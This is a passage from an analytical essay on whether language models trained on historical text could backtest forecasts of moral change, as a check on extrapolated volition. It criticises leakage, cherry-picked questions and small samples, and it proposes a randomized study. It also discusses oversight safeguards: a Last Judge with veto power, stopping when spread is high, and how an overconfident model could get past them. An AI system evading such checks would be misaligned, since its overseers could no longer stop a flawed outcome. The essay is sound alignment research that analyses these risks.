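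Hindsight also affected their test, because every historical model started out as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. The model standing in for the thirteenth century had therefore been trained on text about the abolition of slavery. Instructing a modern model to forget doesn't solve this. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which telling a model to ignore what it had learned left a 52 per cent gap between simulated and true ignorance.

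The cleaner solution is to train a model from scratch on old text, and several teams have done so. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, present a smaller one called TypewriterLM and mention the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *History LLMs* describes researchers in Zurich and Mannheim who want to use such models to reconstruct what people believed in the past and to forecast elections. Elections would make a good first test because there are many of them and the results are on record.

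Even these models contain some knowledge of later events. Talkie gives descriptions of events after 1930 a lower probability than earlier ones, as it should, but it can also supply details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues attribute this to imperfect filtering of the old texts. They also used modern Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, and acknowledge that this makes its behaviour anachronistic.

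Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. By a strict standard, no model could describe more than 0.1 per cent of the events after its cutoff. But the chat version of talkie could describe only 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM only 6.2 per cent. A model that can recall so little of its intended training data may well have been trained on later text that it can't recall either.

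One leak they traced concerned the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. A library catalogue had dated a long-running series by the year it began, so volumes from after 1913 got through the filter. The Act is close to the kind of event a moral backtest would require the model to predict. Leaked values would also be hard to find because, as Luo and colleagues point out, somebody would have to get particular answers from the model and judge them. A single modern introduction to an old book could teach the model that later readers would find the book shocking.

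The nearest thing to a moral backtest so far is a small check in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had talkie complete sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household, and compared the completions with the earliest Gallup polls on the same subjects. The completions matched the majority view on five of the eight questions. Tossing a coin for each question would do at least as well 36 per cent of the time. The polls date from 1936 or later, and Gallup's series only begins in 1935, so the check can't establish that talkie has the right starting state for 1930, and it doesn't test a forecast of change.

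People's impressions of the past can't fill the gap in the polls, because they change too easily to be a standard for judging a forecast. In the main experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 240 people rated, from 1 to 7, how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest. In the group that then tried to predict talkie's moral verdicts, the average rating fell from 5.5 to 4.7 within one short session.

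### Few cases, and the wrong target

Suppose somebody fixes the leaks and the model correctly predicts from the records of 1930 that Americans would come to accept interracial marriage, contraception, premarital sex and women in high office. A rule that people always become more permissive would have predicted all four changes. Opinions on such subjects tend to move together, so the four correct predictions count as fewer than four independent successes. If changes in opinion on twelve questions have an average correlation of 0.5, their average provides about as much information as the average of two independent questions.

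The choice of questions can also make the model look better than it is. Yakura and colleagues ranked questions from the General Social Survey by how far opinion had moved and chose the one with the largest shift in each category. This suited their purpose because they wanted people to notice a contrast with the present, but in a backtest it would guarantee that the no-change forecast did badly. A fair list would include questions on which opinion barely moved, and some on which it shifted and then returned to where it started.

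A deeper difficulty is that history records what people came to believe, whereas extrapolated volition concerns what they would have believed after reflecting well. Suppose a village gave up feuding because the police arrived and the two angriest families emigrated. A model that predicted this would pass the backtest, even though nobody in the village had reconsidered anything. But a model would fail if it correctly predicted that the villagers would have given up feuding fifty years earlier had they thought about it. When a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he meant to extrapolate historical trends in people's wishes, he said he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind.

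Researchers could try to separate the two by simulating a different history. Yakura and colleagues suggest continuing a 1930 model to 1950 in two versions, one of them trained on text that never mentions the Second World War. They note that somebody would have to write that text, because nearly everything published at the time mentions the war, and that no record exists to check this version's answers against. Those answers would be conclusions nobody has reached, like those in the last row of the table.

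Their other suggestion, which is more useful for predicting Fred, is to train a model on one person's writings up to a certain date and test it on the later ones. With a few hundred people who kept diaries for decades, a modeller could measure how well the model predicts individuals over a long period, and the cases would be more independent than a country's opinions on related questions. However, diarists are unusual people, and each diary records only one of the ways its writer's views could have developed.

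### Whether failure would be visible

Yudkowsky considered the possibility that human moral judgment depends on some power of the living brain that no computer can match. He wrote that the attempt to extrapolate volition would then "fail early, visibly, and harmlessly", because the system would detect that it couldn't predict people's moral judgments.

This is probably right for the failure he described. A system that couldn't predict what people say about Steve this week would get thousands of forecasts wrong, and its builders would notice before they relied on it. But the claim doesn't cover a system that predicts this week's judgments well and goes wrong only over longer periods. Two rules for combining arguments gave the same prediction for one class on eating meat, but their predictions were 29 points apart after eight classes. If we can observe only the first class, both rules will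 pass even though at least one of them is wrong.

Yudkowsky's other safeguard, that the system should stop when spread and muddle are too high, relies on the system's own estimate of the spread. An overconfident model would underestimate the spread, and the system would continue when it should stop. Builders could run many different models that fit the data equally well and stop the system whenever the models' predictions differ. This would expose the problem with the two rules, but models trained on the same flawed answers might all make the same wrong predictions. A mistaken forecast may also come true because people heard it.

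He expected that populations would be easier to predict than individuals. For example, he imagined a system with 99 per cent confidence that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing on something. To check with the usual 95 per cent confidence that such claims fail no more than one time in a hundred, we would need about 300 of them with known answers and no failures, but we have no known answers for extended reflection by the whole of humanity.

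Yudkowsky left open whether a Last Judge would have to check the outcome before the system acted, and said that it would be hard to set one up safely. In his view, the programmers and the judge may switch the system off but may not steer it. If the judge says no, the programmers should get about three tries, because going through sixteen designs until one passes would show that they had never understood the problem.

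A simple calculation supports him. If every design is faulty and the judge wrongly approves one in ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 27 per cent after three independent tries and 81 per cent after sixteen.

A judge is worth having because they could stop an outcome that nearly everyone would recognise as a disaster, such as a solar system full of paperclips. But the judge's approval isn't evidence that the prediction was accurate, because they could approve a pleasant world that humanity would never have chosen. For a long-distance extrapolation, the judge can rely on little except the system's own explanation, and Hall and colleagues' participants defended reversed opinions with much less encouragement. The judge therefore can't replace the missing row of data. Yudkowsky also wrote that he would trust a design only to the extent that he saw it work, which is a stricter standard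 than a judge's approval.

### A study that researchers could run now

No existing dataset combines repeated questions, random assignment, long follow-up and forecasts made in advance, but a single study could. Researchers might begin by asking 6,000 adults the same 30 moral questions three times over a month to learn each person's usual answers and how much they vary. The questions should include some that divide people, some that don't, and pairs in which a small change of wording reverses the meaning.

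Three coin tosses would then decide what each household does over the next eight weeks:

- Half of the households get arguments for and against various positions, and half get none. Among those who get them, some people receive two pairs of arguments and others eight, in random order.
- Half spend an afternoon each week on a shared task, such as cooking for a charity, with people they would not normally meet. The other half do the same work with people much like themselves.
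- Half discuss the questions with an AI assistant instructed to inform them without taking sides. The other half agree to use no AI for moral or personal questions until the study ends.

This makes eight groups of about 750 people each. Assigning whole households to the same group keeps an assistant's arguments from spreading between groups through relatives who live together, though they can still spread between neighbours. Some people assigned to go without AI will use it anyway, so the researchers should record everyone's use as well as they can and compare people by the group they were assigned to, regardless of use.

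Each coin toss splits the participants into two groups of about 3,000, enough to measure a difference in support for a position to within about 2.5 percentage points. If a third of the participants drop out, the margin is about 3 points. Comparing two groups of 750 gives a margin of about 5 points. Assigning households rather than individuals would widen all these margins a little.

Before the coin tosses, every team with a model would submit probabilities for the answers each person would give in each of the eight groups, one week, six months and two years after the eight weeks end. The answers would not exist yet, so no model could have learned them from its training data. An independent body would keep the forecasts sealed so that they could not influence the participants. The researchers would score the forecasts against the hedged no-change forecast. They should also ask a friend of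 each participant to make the same predictions, since a model that predicts people no better than their friends do deserves little trust.

The middle stage would be the most informative. The researchers would release the results for people who got two pairs of arguments and keep the results for eight pairs sealed. The teams could adjust their models and then forecast the results for eight pairs. They could also see the answers from one week and six months before making a final forecast for two years. Both forecasts are small versions of the step from observed to extended reflection, but here the researchers can check the answers. A model that can't forecast from two pairs to eight shouldn't be used to forecast fifty years of reflection, and this test would expose the failure early and harmlessly, as Yudkowsky would want.

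The study would also collect data for the test of endorsed change. At the start, participants would say which ways of changing their minds they would accept. After six months and again after two years, they would see their old and new answers and say whether they were glad of the change. A randomly chosen half would first learn everything the researchers knew about the change's likely causes, including the order of the arguments and how many people in other groups had changed in the same direction. If people withdrew their approval after learning this, uninformed approval would be the wrong measure of endorsement to use in a model.

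If the model showed skill throughout, researchers could place some trust in its forecasts of how similar volunteers respond to a few months of argument, company and AI assistance. The repeated questions would help them estimate how many people each treatment changed much more precisely, but still only as a range. No participant would have become wiser than any living person or had a hatred like Fred's edited out, so the study could not test the model's forecasts of those changes.
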